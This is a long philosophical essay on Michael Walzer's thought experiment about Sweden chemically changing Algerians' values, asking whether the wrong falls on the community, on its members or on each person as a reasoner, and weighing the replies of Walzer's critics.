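# Changing a population's values: is the wrong done to the community or to each person?

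## What does it mean to wrong people by changing their values?

In *The Moral Standing of States*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1980) imagined that Sweden had a chemical it could put in Algeria's water supply. The chemical would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat and leave nobody with a sense of loss. Walzer held that Sweden should not use it, even if social democracy is far better than the repressive religious regime his imaginary Algerians live under.

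This thought experiment (the chemical case, from here on) belongs to a long debate in moral and political philosophy about what outsiders may do to a people for its own good. Someone can accept Walzer's verdict and still be unsure why it is right, because the Swedes would be interfering with several things at once. Algeria is a community whose religion and politics took shape over a long history. Its people carry on that way of life. Each of them is also a reasoner who can test their own views and give them up. The question is which of these has the complaint against Sweden, and stating it precisely requires some terms.

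### Harming and wronging

Many philosophers start by defining harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. To wrong someone is to violate a claim they hold against you, which means failing to do what you owe them. Harming and wronging usually go together. A thief who takes your bicycle leaves you worse off and violates your claim to it.

An act can wrong a person and still leave them better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives an example from the philosopher James Woodward. A ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat on a plane because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still denied him the equal treatment he was owed. Woodward argues that racial discrimination is unfair and stigmatising however it affects a person's other interests.

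The distinction matters here because the Algerians may well be better off overall. They get security and civil liberties, women get equal treatment, and nobody misses the old ways. If there could be no wrong without harm, Sweden's defenders could settle the matter by pointing to these results. One way to resist them is to widen the idea of harm. Shiffrin, another philosopher whom the entry discusses, imagines a gold bar that drops from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. On her view the bar harms you, even though the gold more than makes up for the injury. Losing a culture might likewise harm people who gain overall. Critics doubt that anyone can make this broader notion precise, but the dispute over the chemical doesn't depend on it. The dispute requires only that a person can have a claim against certain treatment, whatever its results.

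Wronging someone is also narrower than acting wrongly. A man who fells a thousand-year-old tree for fun may act wrongly, but it would be odd to say that he wronged the tree. One could coherently view the chemical case in the same way, as the loss of a way of life that leaves no one in particular with a grievance. On the accounts that follow, there is also a victim.

### Beliefs, preferences and values

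Take one imaginary Algerian, a grocer called Samir, and one issue, whether the shops in his town should close for Friday prayers.

Samir *believes* that closing the shops brings more people to the mosque. This is a claim about facts, and counting attendance could show him that it is false. He *prefers* that the shops close this Friday rather than stay open. A preference ranks options, and it can change with circumstances. If his rent doubles, he may come to prefer opening. He also *values* the town's practice of stopping to pray together. He thinks the practice is good, he thinks it gives him reasons to act, and he would be sorry if it ended.

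The doubled rent may change Samir's preference without changing his values. He may open his shop but hate doing it, feel uneasy behind the counter, think well of the baker who stayed shut, and go on teaching his children that Friday is special. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) holds that valuing something is being disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern like this, and that having "this is good" stored in the mind is not enough. Other philosophers identify valuing with a desire, a belief or an emotion, and the argument below doesn't depend on which view is right. But on the dispositional view, Sweden's chemical would have to change what Samir notices, what shames him, whom he admires and what he wants to pass on.

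Beliefs and values are also hard to separate because people value many things only as means. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, describes valuing a thing for the sake of something else as taking on certain reasons because one wants the first to contribute to the second. Suppose Samir valued Friday closing only because it gave shop assistants a rest. If he learns that closing on Mondays would give them more rest, he may change sides without any change in what he ultimately cares about. If he values common prayer for its own sake, the news about rest is irrelevant to that value. So a public information campaign could change a whole town's opinions about Friday closing without changing any of its ultimate values, whereas the chemical acts on the ultimate values themselves.

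### Ways of changing a value

People's values change all the time, mostly without anyone wronging them. We can use Samir again to illustrate the main ways values change.

A neighbour might *argue* with Samir that prayer is worth something only when a person could have been doing something else, so a town that shuts its shops makes the devotion it means to honour worth less. This argument addresses the value directly, and Samir can answer it.

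Samir's values could also change through *example*, without anyone arguing with him. He might spend a year in a town where the shops stay open and find the people there at least as devout as his neighbours at home. Example works partly through feeling and imitation, but he can still ask himself whether these people deserve his admiration.

An *incentive*, such as a tax rebate for shops that open on Fridays, at first changes only what is profitable. Samir may take the money and feel guilty. Over the years, though, the habit of opening may wear away the value that made him feel guilty, which makes incentives harder to classify than arguments.

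*Manipulation* is harder still, since philosophers do not agree on what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and roughly groups most theories of it into three kinds, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Someone might trick Samir into feeling far more guilt about his tired assistants than the facts warrant, or nag and sulk until he gives way. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

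Another way to change people's values is *direct alteration of the brain*, as with the Swedes' bottle. Writers on free will discuss something closely related, which the entry calls "global manipulation". This is the radical reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, typically by neurological engineering, brainwashing or supernatural means.

In this report, *bypassing* means changing someone's mind by a route that does not engage their capacity to weigh reasons. The chemical is as clear a case as anyone could construct. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, much everyday manipulation does not skip the target's reasoning altogether; a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager has usually thought about it. Broadening the word to cover every non-rational influence would include things few people object to, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does,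 or dressing up for an interview. Because the chemical is such an extreme case, it works well in a thought experiment, but the result is harder to apply to the many disputed cases that are less extreme.

### Three candidates for the victim

On the **group account**, Sweden wrongs the Algerian community itself, over and above any wrong it does to the community's members.

On the **membership account**, Sweden wrongs individual Algerians, as members who share in making a common life.

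According to the **rational agency account**, Sweden wrongs each Algerian as a reasoner, whatever community they belong to. *Rational agency* here means a person's capacity to form, test and revise beliefs and values based on reasons.

Suppose someone warned Samir the day before. He could object on Algeria's behalf. He could say that the Swedes were about to take away something he and his neighbours were making together. Or he could say that the Swedes were about to change his mind without giving him anything to think about. He could make all three complaints, but each needs different premises.

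Walzer's wording suggests that people are wronged as members of a community. *Communal integrity* is his term for a political community's claim to develop its own institutions and culture without outsiders determining them, and he says that the idea gets its force from the rights of living men and women to live as members of a historic community. Yet in discussing the Nicaraguan revolution of 1979, he says both that Nicaraguans as a group had a right to shape their own political institutions and that individual Nicaraguans had a right to live under institutions so shaped. This leaves open whether the right of Nicaraguans "as a group" belongs to Nicaragua or to Nicaraguans together.

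### "Its" right and "their" right

The political philosopher Peter Jones addresses this ambiguity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*. He first sets aside rights that individuals have because they belong to a group. For example, a student has a right to use the university library, and a librarian who turns her away without cause infringes her right, not the university's. Similarly, if each member of an indigenous minority may fish in certain waters, the right belongs to each member, even if no other people has it. A group right is one that the group holds as a group, and the usual example is a nation's right to determine its own affairs.

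There are two ways to understand a group's right. On the *corporate* conception, the group is a single entity with its own moral standing, and it holds the right much as a person would. On the *collective* conception, a number of people hold the right jointly. None of them holds it separately, but the right is based only on their moral standing as individuals.

Raz gave the most influential version of the collective conception, which sets three conditions for a group to have a right. First, people's interests must be important enough to justify placing a duty on someone else. Second, they must be the interests of individuals, as members of the group, in a good that is public to the group. Third, no single member's interest may be enough to justify the duty alone. Jones gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways would hardly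 be enough to oblige the city to build them. The shared interest of all the pedestrians might be enough, and they would then have a right together that none of them has alone. In the same way, Algerians together could have a right against Sweden based on their shared interest in their way of life, and we would not have to believe that Algeria is a being distinct from Algerians.

Some cases seem to require the corporate conception. A football club has an interest in winning, so it may have an interest in dropping one of its players. The player shares that interest as a member of the club, but only because the club already has it. A club also stays the same club as its players change, and people often think of nations this way, as when they speak of one nation's historic title to a territory across many generations. If the members instead hold the right jointly, then strictly speaking every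 birth or death produces a new right-holder. Jones thinks this may matter little in practice, as long as the members' interests stay reasonably continuous.

Which groups could hold a corporate right depends on what rights are for. On the *choice theory*, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so only beings that can choose have rights. The philosopher Adina Preda concludes that only organised groups with decision-making procedures qualify. The Algerian state would then qualify, but the Algerian people, considered apart from it, might not. On the *interest theory*, a right protects its holder's interests. Dwight Newman, who develops such a theory for groups, extends rights to churches, cultural groups and hockey teams. Sceptics such as Jan Narveson reject corporate rights altogether. Narveson argues that only individuals literally decide, value or deliberate, so a group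 with rights apart from its members is a fiction.

The collective conception avoids that objection but faces another. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that the conception treats nations like stamp collectors, as mere collections of individuals united by a shared interest. Anyone who accepts this conception and thinks the end of a way of life is worse than the end of a hobby must explain the whole difference by how much the interests matter to the people who have them, though that explanation may be right.

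The group account needs a corporate right. The membership account needs only a collective right, or rights that each person has because they belong to the group, or both, as Walzer's remark about Nicaragua suggests. The rational agency account needs no group right.

### What turns on the answer

All three accounts condemn Sweden in the case as Walzer tells it. They part company once the details shift.

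Suppose the Swedes dose only Samir, and Algerian religion and politics carry on as before. On the rational agency account, this wrongs him as fully as dosing the whole country's water would. On the group account, Algeria seems to have suffered little wrong. On the membership account, Samir has lost his part in the common life, but his neighbours have lost very little.

Now suppose that Sweden replaces Algeria's courts and councils with Swedish ones by force, without tampering with anyone's mind. The group and membership accounts give an immediate reason to object. The rational agency account does not, because nobody's reason has been bypassed, so its defenders would have to object on other grounds, such as the wrongness of coercion.

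In a third test case, honest persuasion, Swedish broadcasters argue openly for social democracy, and after thirty years most Algerians agree with them. The rational agency account gives no ground for complaint. On the other two accounts, the answer depends on whether outsiders determined the result or only contributed to it. Walzer concedes that this line is hard to draw, and he does not mean to rule out every attempt by one state to influence another.

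The accounts also differ over who could consent. People can often release others from what they owe them. Suppose nine in ten Algerians ask for the chemical. On the rational agency account, Sweden could perhaps give it to those who ask, but it may not put it in the water, because the others drink the water too. If Algerians hold the right jointly, no single person's consent or refusal settles the matter, and they need some way of deciding together. If the right belongs to Algeria as a corporate body, whoever has the authority to act for Algeria could waive its claim. If that were the only claim at stake, Sweden could then put the chemical in the water even though the remaining tenth refused.

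## What is Walzer's thought experiment, and how does he argue from it?

Walzer invented the chemical during a dispute about war. His book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) starts from what he calls the legalist paradigm, which treats states much as domestic law treats persons. Each state has a right to its territory and independence, any armed attack on these is a crime, and only such an attack justifies going to war. Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, counts five revisions that Walzer made to this paradigm, three of which permit intervention for reasons other than self-defence or law enforcement. None of the revisions permits an invasion merely because a country's government is undemocratic or unjust.

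Four critics thought this was far too restrictive. Richard Wasserstrom complained that the theory ultimately gives the rights of states, rather than those of individuals, an "exalted, primary status". Gerald Doppelt wrote that the book ranks the rights of existing states above individual rights, and David Luban and Charles Beitz (1979), in *Bounded morality*, made similar arguments. According to the *Introduction* (2009) to a journal symposium on Walzer, the critics held that borders matter morally only to the extent that they help protect universal human rights. On that view, a tyrant's borders deserve little respect, and an outside power that could replace him with a tolerable loss of life might wrong nobody by doing so.

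Walzer replied in *The Moral Standing of States*. The chemical case is late in the paper, on pages 225 and 226, and relies on ideas from earlier pages.

### The "fit" between a people and its government

Walzer begins by saying that he was defending the political community that usually underlies a state, not the state itself. The community's members have obligations to one another, and their government is only a means of protecting their common life. A tyrannical government turns against the people it is meant to serve, and his critics conclude that foreigners may then overthrow it. Walzer thinks they usually may not, because of what he calls "fit".

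A government fits a community to the degree that it represents the community's political life. Walzer applies this test twice, and Mueller explains the two uses as internal and external legitimacy. *Internal* legitimacy, which concerns what citizens may do, requires a democratic fit, and citizens are free to rebel where it is missing. For *external* legitimacy, which concerns what foreigners may do, another kind of fit is enough. Habit, religious conviction and old loyalties can tie people to a regime that no democrat would endorse. So citizens may be entitled to overthrow a government that foreigners have to leave alone. Walzer says only that foreign officials must act *as if* such a government were legitimate, unless the lack of fit is "radically apparent".

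Mueller finds two arguments for this presumption. The first is that foreigners are poor judges of a country's loyalties because they have not lived through its quarrels and reconciliations. The second appeals to *self-determination*, a people's shaping of its own political institutions through its own political process. Walzer takes this idea from John Stuart Mill, who held that a people must seek its own freedom, just as a person must cultivate their own virtue, because no outside force can supply either.

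Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed only at a government could take anything more from its people if that government already denies them their rights. Walzer answers that people who have a right to rebel also have a right not to. They may think a rebellion would fail, or be used to the old regime, or be loyal to its leaders. An invader overrides these judgments and attachments in favour of its own ideas of justice and prudence.

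Walzer's example is Nicaragua, where rebels lost a first round of fighting against the Somoza government in August and September 1978 and won in the summer of 1979. In between, they re-armed and brought new groups into their front through negotiations that forced them to commit themselves fairly explicitly to the kind of regime they hoped to create. Luban thought outsiders should have rescued the rebels in 1978. Walzer objects that a rescue would have cut the bargaining short, and that the intervening state and its favourite faction would then have decided what Nicaragua became. Wasserstrom had said the individual right in question amounts to a right to live in almost any sort of civil society, but Walzer replies that it is a right to live in one "of a Nicaraguan sort".

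### What each stipulation removes

War is a bad test of these claims, because someone might oppose invading Nicaragua only because people would die. So Walzer designed a case without an invasion, and he chose details that remove most of the other reasons a reader might have for agreeing with him.

The chemical goes into the water supply, so the intervention involves no fighting. Walzer's critics would permit an intervention only if the good it did was in proportion to the harm, and that condition is easy to meet when there are no casualties.

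The Algerians feel no loss afterwards, so there is no grief or resentment. Nobody will resist the Swedes either, yet Walzer says earlier in the paper that the ban on invasion rests on the expectation that citizens will resist, because they value their own community. If a clear majority welcomed the invaders, he says, it would be odd to accuse the invaders of any crime. So if the Swedes do wrong, the wrong has to lie in what they do to Algerians with the loyalties they have before they drink the water.

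In Walzer's thought experiment, Algerian revolutionaries promised a secular democracy with equal rights, but their struggles produced a military dictatorship and a religious "republic" without civil or political liberties. The regime still has deep roots in Algerian history, religion and political culture. Walzer admits that its popularity has never faced a democratic test, but says there can be no doubt that it is an Algerian regime. By stipulating this, he gives up one of his own best arguments, that real foreigners should hold back partly because they can't tell whether a government fits its people. Since the story takes the fit as given, the objection can't be that the Swedes are ignorant, and only the argument from self-determination is left.

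Women fare worst, since the new regime has returned them to their traditional subordination to patriarchal authority. Walzer's verdict would have been easier to defend if he had imagined an Algeria that was merely undemocratic. Because he includes the subordination of women, he can't defend his verdict by saying that the oppression is mild or that it affects only a handful of dissidents.

The chemical gives the Algerians the knowledge, capacity and will to create institutions that respect security and civil liberties and treat women as equals. They build the new regime themselves, and life is better afterward. Mill thought that no external force could make a people free. Walzer supposes that the chemical can, so he can't object that the intervention would fail.

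Finally, Walzer assumes a reader who values Swedish social democracy far above what the Algerians have, and says that the force of the argument depends on this. A relativist who thought neither regime better would agree with him too easily. He claims that the Swedish regime is much better and that it would still be wrong for Sweden to bring it about in Algeria this way.

Walzer thinks this leaves communal integrity as the only question. I doubt many readers will agree. An army can replace a government without changing people's beliefs, but the chemical erases the Algerians' political and religious culture from their minds. Some readers may therefore object that it bypasses each person's reason, without thinking about communities at all.

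### From the case to the verdict

Walzer's own explanation of the verdict is brief. The historical religion and politics of Algeria are "values for the Algerian people", and an outsider's valuation cannot override them. With the surrounding pages filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rights distribute authority. To say that people have a right over some matter is to say that they may decide it and that others may not, however well-meaning the others are.
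2. Living men and women have a right to live as members of a historic community, and to express the culture they inherit through political forms that they work out among themselves.
3. So authority over those political forms lies with the members of the community, and outsiders lack it.
4. The members keep this authority even if they use it badly, and even though they never chose their religion and politics from a range of alternatives.
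5. Outsiders must therefore respect a regime that fits its community in some way. They may disregard it only in exceptional cases, such as when a government massacres or enslaves its people.
6. The Algerian regime fits Algeria, and (Walzer must be assuming) it falls under none of the exceptions.
7. By using the chemical, the Swedes would be the ones to decide what religion and politics Algerians have.
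8. So the Swedes have no right to use it, even though a better regime would follow.

Walzer's argument depends heavily on the idea that rights distribute authority. An official who could pick a better husband for a woman than she could still has no right to pick one, because the choice is hers. Walzer thinks communal rights work in a similar way, but cover political choices instead of personal ones. He says his critics hold a "utilitarianism of rights", a notion he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, and so treat the enjoyment of rights as something to maximise. By that measure the chemical does very well, since it gives a whole country civil liberties without killing anyone. But if rights determine who may decide, Sweden can't justify its decision by the number of people who end up with more rights.

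The claim that Algerians keep their authority without ever having chosen their way of life is more vulnerable. The critics can point out that within a country, only the uncoerced choices of minimally rational people are protected, and that people under a dictatorship are not choosing freely. Walzer replies that an authoritarian regime is not a sign of collective derangement, since it may reflect a widely shared view of the world, which can be mistaken without being insane. He concedes that the Algerians did not freely choose their regime, but adds that no people has ever chosen its institutions at a single moment from the full range of alternatives. Institutions come out of long struggles. Protecting communities only when those struggles had the approved result would be like protecting individuals only when they had reached the approved opinions.

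This is a good answer to the complaint that Algerians never had a full range of options, but a weaker one to the complaint that some Algerians have kept others from choosing. It is hard to say that people worked out their political forms "among themselves" when half of them live under the authority of the other half, and Walzer's critics pressed him on who exactly the community is.

Walzer thinks the intervention would be wrong even if some Algerians were already campaigning for change. He argues that foreigners can't judge how strong a democratic or feminist movement is, and that they must not treat it as a substitute for the whole people until it has enough support to transform Algerian politics on its own. That might take a long time and many compromises, and the movement that finally won would differ from the one that began. He regards this process as valuable in itself, even when it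 is ugly and its outcome is unjust.

Walzer admits that it may seem paradoxical to give Algerians a right to a state that violates their rights. It is less paradoxical because these rights are held against different people. Individuals have a right against foreigners to a state of their own, and a right against their own officials to political and civil liberty. The dictators already violate the Algerians' right to liberty, and Sweden could also wrong them by violating their right to a state of their own.

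Walzer goes further and says that the right to civil liberty is meaningless without the right to a state, because people can enforce rights only within a political community that recognises them. This is a reasonable worry about a world government or a foreign occupation, but it does little to show that Sweden would be wrong to use the chemical. Algeria would still be a political community afterwards, and it would recognise more rights than before. To condemn Sweden, Walzer needs the stronger claim that the old community's members had the authority to decide what their country became.

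### Does the right belong to the members or to the community?

The critics accused Walzer of setting a collective above its members, so it matters who holds the right in the second premise. That premise comes from page 211, where Walzer grounds communal integrity in the rights of living people. He promises to show how outsiders violate these individual rights when they deny a community's integrity, even with benevolent intentions. He does so near the end of the paper, where he says that when outsiders break into a self-governing community, its individual members lose their participation in a development that can only go on inside it.

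The symposium's *Introduction* gives the same order of dependence. On this membership account, a state's right to its territory follows from a people's right to self-determination, which rests on each person's right to work out with others, free from outside interference, what a good life is.

Some of Walzer's phrases suggest the group account. He writes that the community rests on a contract among "the living, the dead, and those who are yet to be born", a phrase from the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. A community that includes the dead sounds like something more than its present members. He also says that the Algerian *people* have a right to a state, and refuses to let any movement stand in for "the people as a whole". He says Algeria's religion and politics are values for the Algerian people "even though individual Algerians have not chosen" them.

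None of these lines seems decisive. Walzer calls the contract a metaphor for a moral understanding that takes shape over a long period, and he then traces the force of communal integrity to people alive now. Burke's contract explains how the Algerian way of life arose, while the rights of the living explain why Sweden has to respect it. When Walzer speaks of the right of a people, he could easily mean a right that Algerians hold jointly. His remark about individual Algerians is more troublesome because it seems to separate what the people value from what its members value. But he denies only that they *chose* their religion and politics. Samir the grocer did not choose his faith, but he would still be sorry to see the town stop closing for Friday prayers.

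So the membership account fits the text better, though not perfectly. Walzer had no great need to make it fit perfectly, because either account would have worked against people who were defending invasions. He says he is inclined to think that individual rights derive from our ideas about personality and moral agency. That remark could support a quite different objection to the chemical, but Walzer moves on to how people get their rights enforced.

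### How far the rule reaches

Walzer allows foreign armies to intervene in three kinds of case. The first is a struggle for national liberation, where a state contains more than one political community and one of them is in active revolt. The second is a civil war in which another power has already intervened, where intervening on the opposite side may be justified. The third is when a government massacres or enslaves its own people, and in 1980 he added the expulsion of very large numbers of them. As an example, he says India could have justified its invasion of what became Bangladesh by pointing to the millions of refugees as easily as to the tens of thousands of murdered men and women.

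Walzer says that when a government massacres or enslaves its people, outsiders should assume either that it doesn't fit the community or that there is no community left. He doesn't say that the right to life outweighs communal integrity in such cases. Outsiders can also assume that the victims condemn what is happening to them. They can't assume this about what he calls "ordinary" oppression, since people often judge their own governments by standards that aren't democratic.

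The line between ordinary oppression and enslavement is hard to draw. Mueller reads Walzer as holding that a people can be self-determining even under bloody repression, whereas for Luban such repression would violate basic rights to security and so could justify war. Walzer himself broadens the category of enslavement when discussing apartheid South Africa. Activists described black South Africans as slaves in effect, and he thinks that if this description is accurate, it would be reasonable to put them in the same category as legal slaves. Someone could then ask whether the women in his imaginary Algeria are in a similar position. He also says that slaves don't count as participants in self-determination, so if the women were slaves in effect, they could hardly have helped to work out the regime.

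Even a massacre might not justify using the chemical. Walzer's exceptions concern military intervention, and he does not discuss whether Sweden could dose the water if the Algerian regime began killing its people. Presumably a rescuer should do only what is needed to stop the killing, and turning every Algerian into a social democrat goes well beyond that.

In footnote 26, Walzer extends the rule beyond armies. *Just and Unjust Wars* dealt only with military intervention, but he says that its arguments rule out "any external determination of domestic constitutional arrangements", and he points ahead to an example, evidently the chemical. He adds that he doesn't mean to rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure, so his objection can't be just that the Swedes would affect what happens in Algeria. A Swedish boycott in support of women's rights might hurt a great deal, but Algerians would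 still have to decide what to do about it. The Swedes could also argue their case, since Walzer says that anyone may tell a country's citizens that their government is illegitimate, though only the citizens may act on the argument.

Walzer doesn't say where influence becomes determination. He thought he could leave this open because nearly all of his critics were ready to use violence, which clearly counts as determination. That was reasonable in a debate about invasions, but it is less satisfactory for something like a boycott so severe that the Algerians have only one bearable option. Sweden would then have largely determined their decision, even though they would still be the ones making it.

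### Many peoples, many moralities

The 1980 paper explains why outsiders should respect a people's way of life, but says less about why there should be many ways of life if one of them is better. Walzer (1989) takes up this question in *Nation and Universe*, two Tanner Lectures given at Oxford. He distinguishes two kinds of universalism. According to *covering-law universalism*, there is one justice and one correct understanding of the good society for all humanity. According to *reiterative universalism*, the activity of making a morality is universal, but each people repeats it for itself, and the results differ.

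Walzer takes the second idea from the biblical prophet Amos, in whose book God says that he brought the Philistines and the Syrians out of other lands, just as he brought Israel out of Egypt. Each people has its own liberation, and there is no reason to expect them all to end up with the same laws. Walzer also compares peoples to a hundred architects, from different times and places, who each design a home. In principle, they could all get it right with very different buildings. Critics could still find fault with any design, and all the homes would share some features because they are for human beings, but no single perfect home would make the other designs unnecessary.

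Even if the chemical produced a good result, that might not be enough, because Walzer says we value the outcomes of self-determination only insofar as they are self-determined. He adds that a people can't replace the process by copying what someone else has worked out. Algerians who woke up as social democrats would have Sweden's answer without having worked it out themselves. Walzer illustrates the difference with Moses telling the Israelites to choose life. They may choose it freely, but God has already laid down the life they are choosing, so it isn't self-determined. When Jews later argue about how to interpret God's laws, they create a way of life through those arguments, and that way of life is self-determined.

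In the lectures, Walzer also strengthens his position on traditions that nobody chose by saying that a person can inherit a life and still possess it as their own. He says the idea of a life as a project that someone plans and then carries out is only our own collective understanding of individuality. If he is right, the Algerians' religion is no less theirs just because they didn't choose it from a range of alternatives.

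Walzer thinks good intentions don't excuse imperial rule. He describes what he calls the "rights of reiteration", meaning people's rights to run their own lives and to form attachments that reflect their own idea of how to live well. Imperial rule denies people these rights immediately, even if the rulers sincerely hope to restore them later. He also thinks benevolent empires rest on a dangerous belief that the people they rule have lost the capacity to shape their own lives. That criticism fits colonial officials better than the Swedes, who might think Algerians are capable of reform and just want to save them a century of misery. The Swedes needn't hold the Algerians in contempt, though they would still be taking the decision away from them.

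Walzer also discusses the real Algeria in the lectures. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre supported the Algerian nationalists of the FLN against France because he believed that they shared the principles of the French left and would build a just society on them. Walzer calls this a radically false view of the FLN. The revolutionaries in the thought experiment likewise disappoint anyone who supported them in the hope of secular democracy. Walzer holds that a people's right to its own liberation never depended on its arriving at the correct ideology.

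Walzer is less strict about exceptions than he was in 1980. He now says that outsiders cannot forcibly interfere unless a people's choices injure or threaten the lives and liberties of the outsiders themselves or of other innocent people. Read literally, this exception would cover the women in his imaginary Algeria. He seems to have only serious injuries in mind, but he doesn't say whether subordination counts as one.

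Walzer also rejects a compromise proposed by the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who would let local custom largely govern sex, family and friendship while universal principles of reason govern the distribution of goods. Walzer objects that in most of the societies anthropologists study, the rules of kinship are also rules of distribution. They determine who inherits from whom, who defers to whom and who has power over whom. So Sweden couldn't leave the Algerian family to Algerian custom and still insist on equality for Algerian women.

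In the second lecture, Walzer says that nationalist leaders under political pressure tend to invent a single homogeneous tradition and suppress whatever doesn't fit it, and that they are likely to call people who want to revise old customs disloyal. This casts some doubt on his own example. In 1980 he had stipulated that the Algerian regime had deep roots, but the rulers of a religious republic fresh from a revolution would have good reason to claim this themselves, and to claim that the country's feminists were under foreign influence.

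## Who speaks for the community whose way of life is protected?

Suppose Samir the grocer has a sister, Leila. She prays, keeps the fasts and shuts her sewing shop on Fridays. She also wants to inherit as much as her brother and to be free to leave her husband without his permission. Walzer holds that Algeria's religion and politics are values for "the Algerian people", which must include her. But in his story a new elite resists all challenges, and few of the people who decide what counts as the Algerian way of life are like Leila.

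So an objector can say that the phrase "the Algerian people" hides a conflict among Algerians. When Sweden leaves Algeria alone out of respect for its people, it leaves some Algerians in charge of others, partly in the name of those others.

This is awkward for the membership account, because if the regime keeps Leila from taking part in the common life, her right to take part is a strange reason to protect what the regime has made. The group account has a different problem, which is that somebody has to exercise a corporate right. The obvious candidate is the government, so the dictators could end up holding a right that was supposed to protect Algeria from Sweden. Walzer never gives them that right. He claims that Leila's quarrel with the regime belongs to her and her fellow citizens, and that Sweden can't take it over.

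### The critics answer back

Three of the four critics replied to Walzer in the next issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, in summer 1980. *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (Beitz 2009) lists the replies: Beitz's "Nonintervention and Communal Integrity", Luban's "The Romance of the Nation-State" and Doppelt's "Statism without Foundations".

According to the Social Science Library's abstract of *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban (1980) defends basic human rights to security and subsistence and argues that outsiders may breach a state's sovereignty to protect those rights. He calls the unified nation-state a myth. The "romance" in his title is the habit of telling a country's story while glossing over class conflict, violence and repression.

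The charge has some force against the imaginary Algeria. The regime has deep roots, but one side may have been winning the same fight for centuries. A custom's age shows that it is Algerian, but not that the people who live under it would have kept it if they had had a say.

Doppelt had raised a related worry in his earlier paper, which Walzer quotes. Doppelt thought that an outcome decided only by "the balance of internal military might" had no better claim to be called self-determination than one that foreign troops helped decide. Walzer answers that military might never decides a struggle by itself. Soldiers and policemen come from families, villages and classes, and they won't fight for long, or with discipline, unless the regime has some social support. He thinks no foreigner may override that support, even if it is ignorant or passive.

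Walzer is probably right about armies, but a regime can get plenty of support from just the people it favours. If most Algerian men approve of a family law that gives them power over their wives, the police will recruit easily. Their loyalty is good evidence that the rulers are more than a gang, but a foreigner can learn little from it about what Leila wants.

Other readers think Walzer is too indulgent. Sorell (2013), in *Walzer on Community and Emergency*, takes him to accept ways of life that are illiberal but unforced, and argues that his relativism and exaggerated sympathy for people's attachments make his position unacceptable. The charge of relativism doesn't fit the chemical case well, since Walzer assumes there that Swedish social democracy is far better. The word "unforced" is a bigger problem for Walzer, since he describes his Algeria as brutally repressive, and some of its customs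 survive because people who break them get hurt.

### Winning support at home

Walzer answers that Algeria's democrats and feminists must win support at home, because foreigners can't judge how strong they are. He gives some good reasons for doubting foreigners' judgment. In a civil war most citizens hide if they can, claim to support whoever controls their district, or try to guess the winner. Revolutions also come as a surprise, as the one against the Shah of Iran did. A Swedish diplomat may be wrong to read Leila's silence as contentment, or to assume that a crowded meeting in the capital represents the nation.

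But if outsiders can't tell how many Algerians support the feminists, they can't tell how many support the dictators either. Walzer's argument therefore depends on the claim that the regime has roots in Algerian culture, which the objector disputes.

McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, objects that Walzer's theory is biased towards governments over their domestic opponents. A government can collect taxes, receive aid from abroad and control what people read. Walzer also seems to accept that other states may help it put down a rebellion in the early stages, which might stop any opposition from growing large enough to count under his theory.

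McMahan adds that the local balance of forces often has little to do with how many people are on each side. The Bosnian Serbs were a minority in the new Bosnian state, but they had access to weapons that the Serb-dominated Yugoslav army had left behind. Walzer lets outsiders intervene to cancel the effect of an earlier foreign intervention. McMahan asks why outsiders may not also cancel other advantages that are just as arbitrary.

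His point carries over to Leila's movement. Women are about half of the population, but they have to campaign under laws that men wrote and in courts that men run. Walzer could reply that outsiders may reduce this disadvantage without taking over. Sweden might broadcast the feminists' speeches, or make a trade agreement depend on letting them publish. That would make the political contest fairer and still leave Algerians to decide it. But this reply would not justify ending the contest by changing what people on both sides believe.

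### McMahan's ideals of self-determination

McMahan defines intervention as an outsider's use of coercion, compulsion or manipulation to bring about or prevent changes in a state's policies or practices. He includes nonviolent cases, such as planting agents who can dictate what another country's newspapers print. He doesn't discuss Walzer's chemical, but it would presumably count as manipulation.

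His main argument is that "self-determination" covers several ideals, which can come apart:

- *Statehood*: the group has a state of its own.
- *Internal control*: the group has effective political control over the parts of its collective life that are essential to its identity and flourishing.
- *Democracy*: all of the group's members are able to take part in governing it.

Poland had a state during the Cold War but little internal control, because the Soviet Union dominated it. A dictatorship free of foreign domination has internal control without democracy. McMahan thinks that internal control is the core of self-determination, and that a people's right to self-determination is primarily a right to such control. Self-determination is also a matter of degree, and a group with statehood, internal control and democracy has the most of it.

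These ideals have different implications for the chemical. The ideal of statehood hardly counts against it, since Algeria would keep its territory and Algerians would still run its government. It might even count in favour, because McMahan says that on a more demanding view, a state belongs to a group only if it acts on behalf of the whole group. By that standard, the old Algeria may have belonged only to its men, and the chemical would make it Leila's state too for the first time.

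The ideal of democracy also seems to support using the chemical, at least judging by Algeria a year later, when women vote and hold office. But no Algerian took part in the decision to put the chemical in the water, which may be the most important political decision in the country's history. Whether Sweden violated that ideal depends on what it requires of outsiders. Beitz's 2009 article uses Philip Pettit's distinction between *promoting* a value and *honouring* it. Someone who promotes Algerian democracy tries to bring about as much of it as possible, and might use the chemical. Someone who honours it refuses to make the Algerians' political decisions for them, even if doing so would bring them more democracy.

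The clearest objection concerns internal control. Religion and politics are surely essential to the identity of Walzer's Algeria, and Sweden would decide both in a day. A defender of Sweden could reply that the Algerians would govern themselves again from the next morning, but they would do so with convictions Sweden had picked. A single day of foreign control would therefore determine how they governed themselves for generations.

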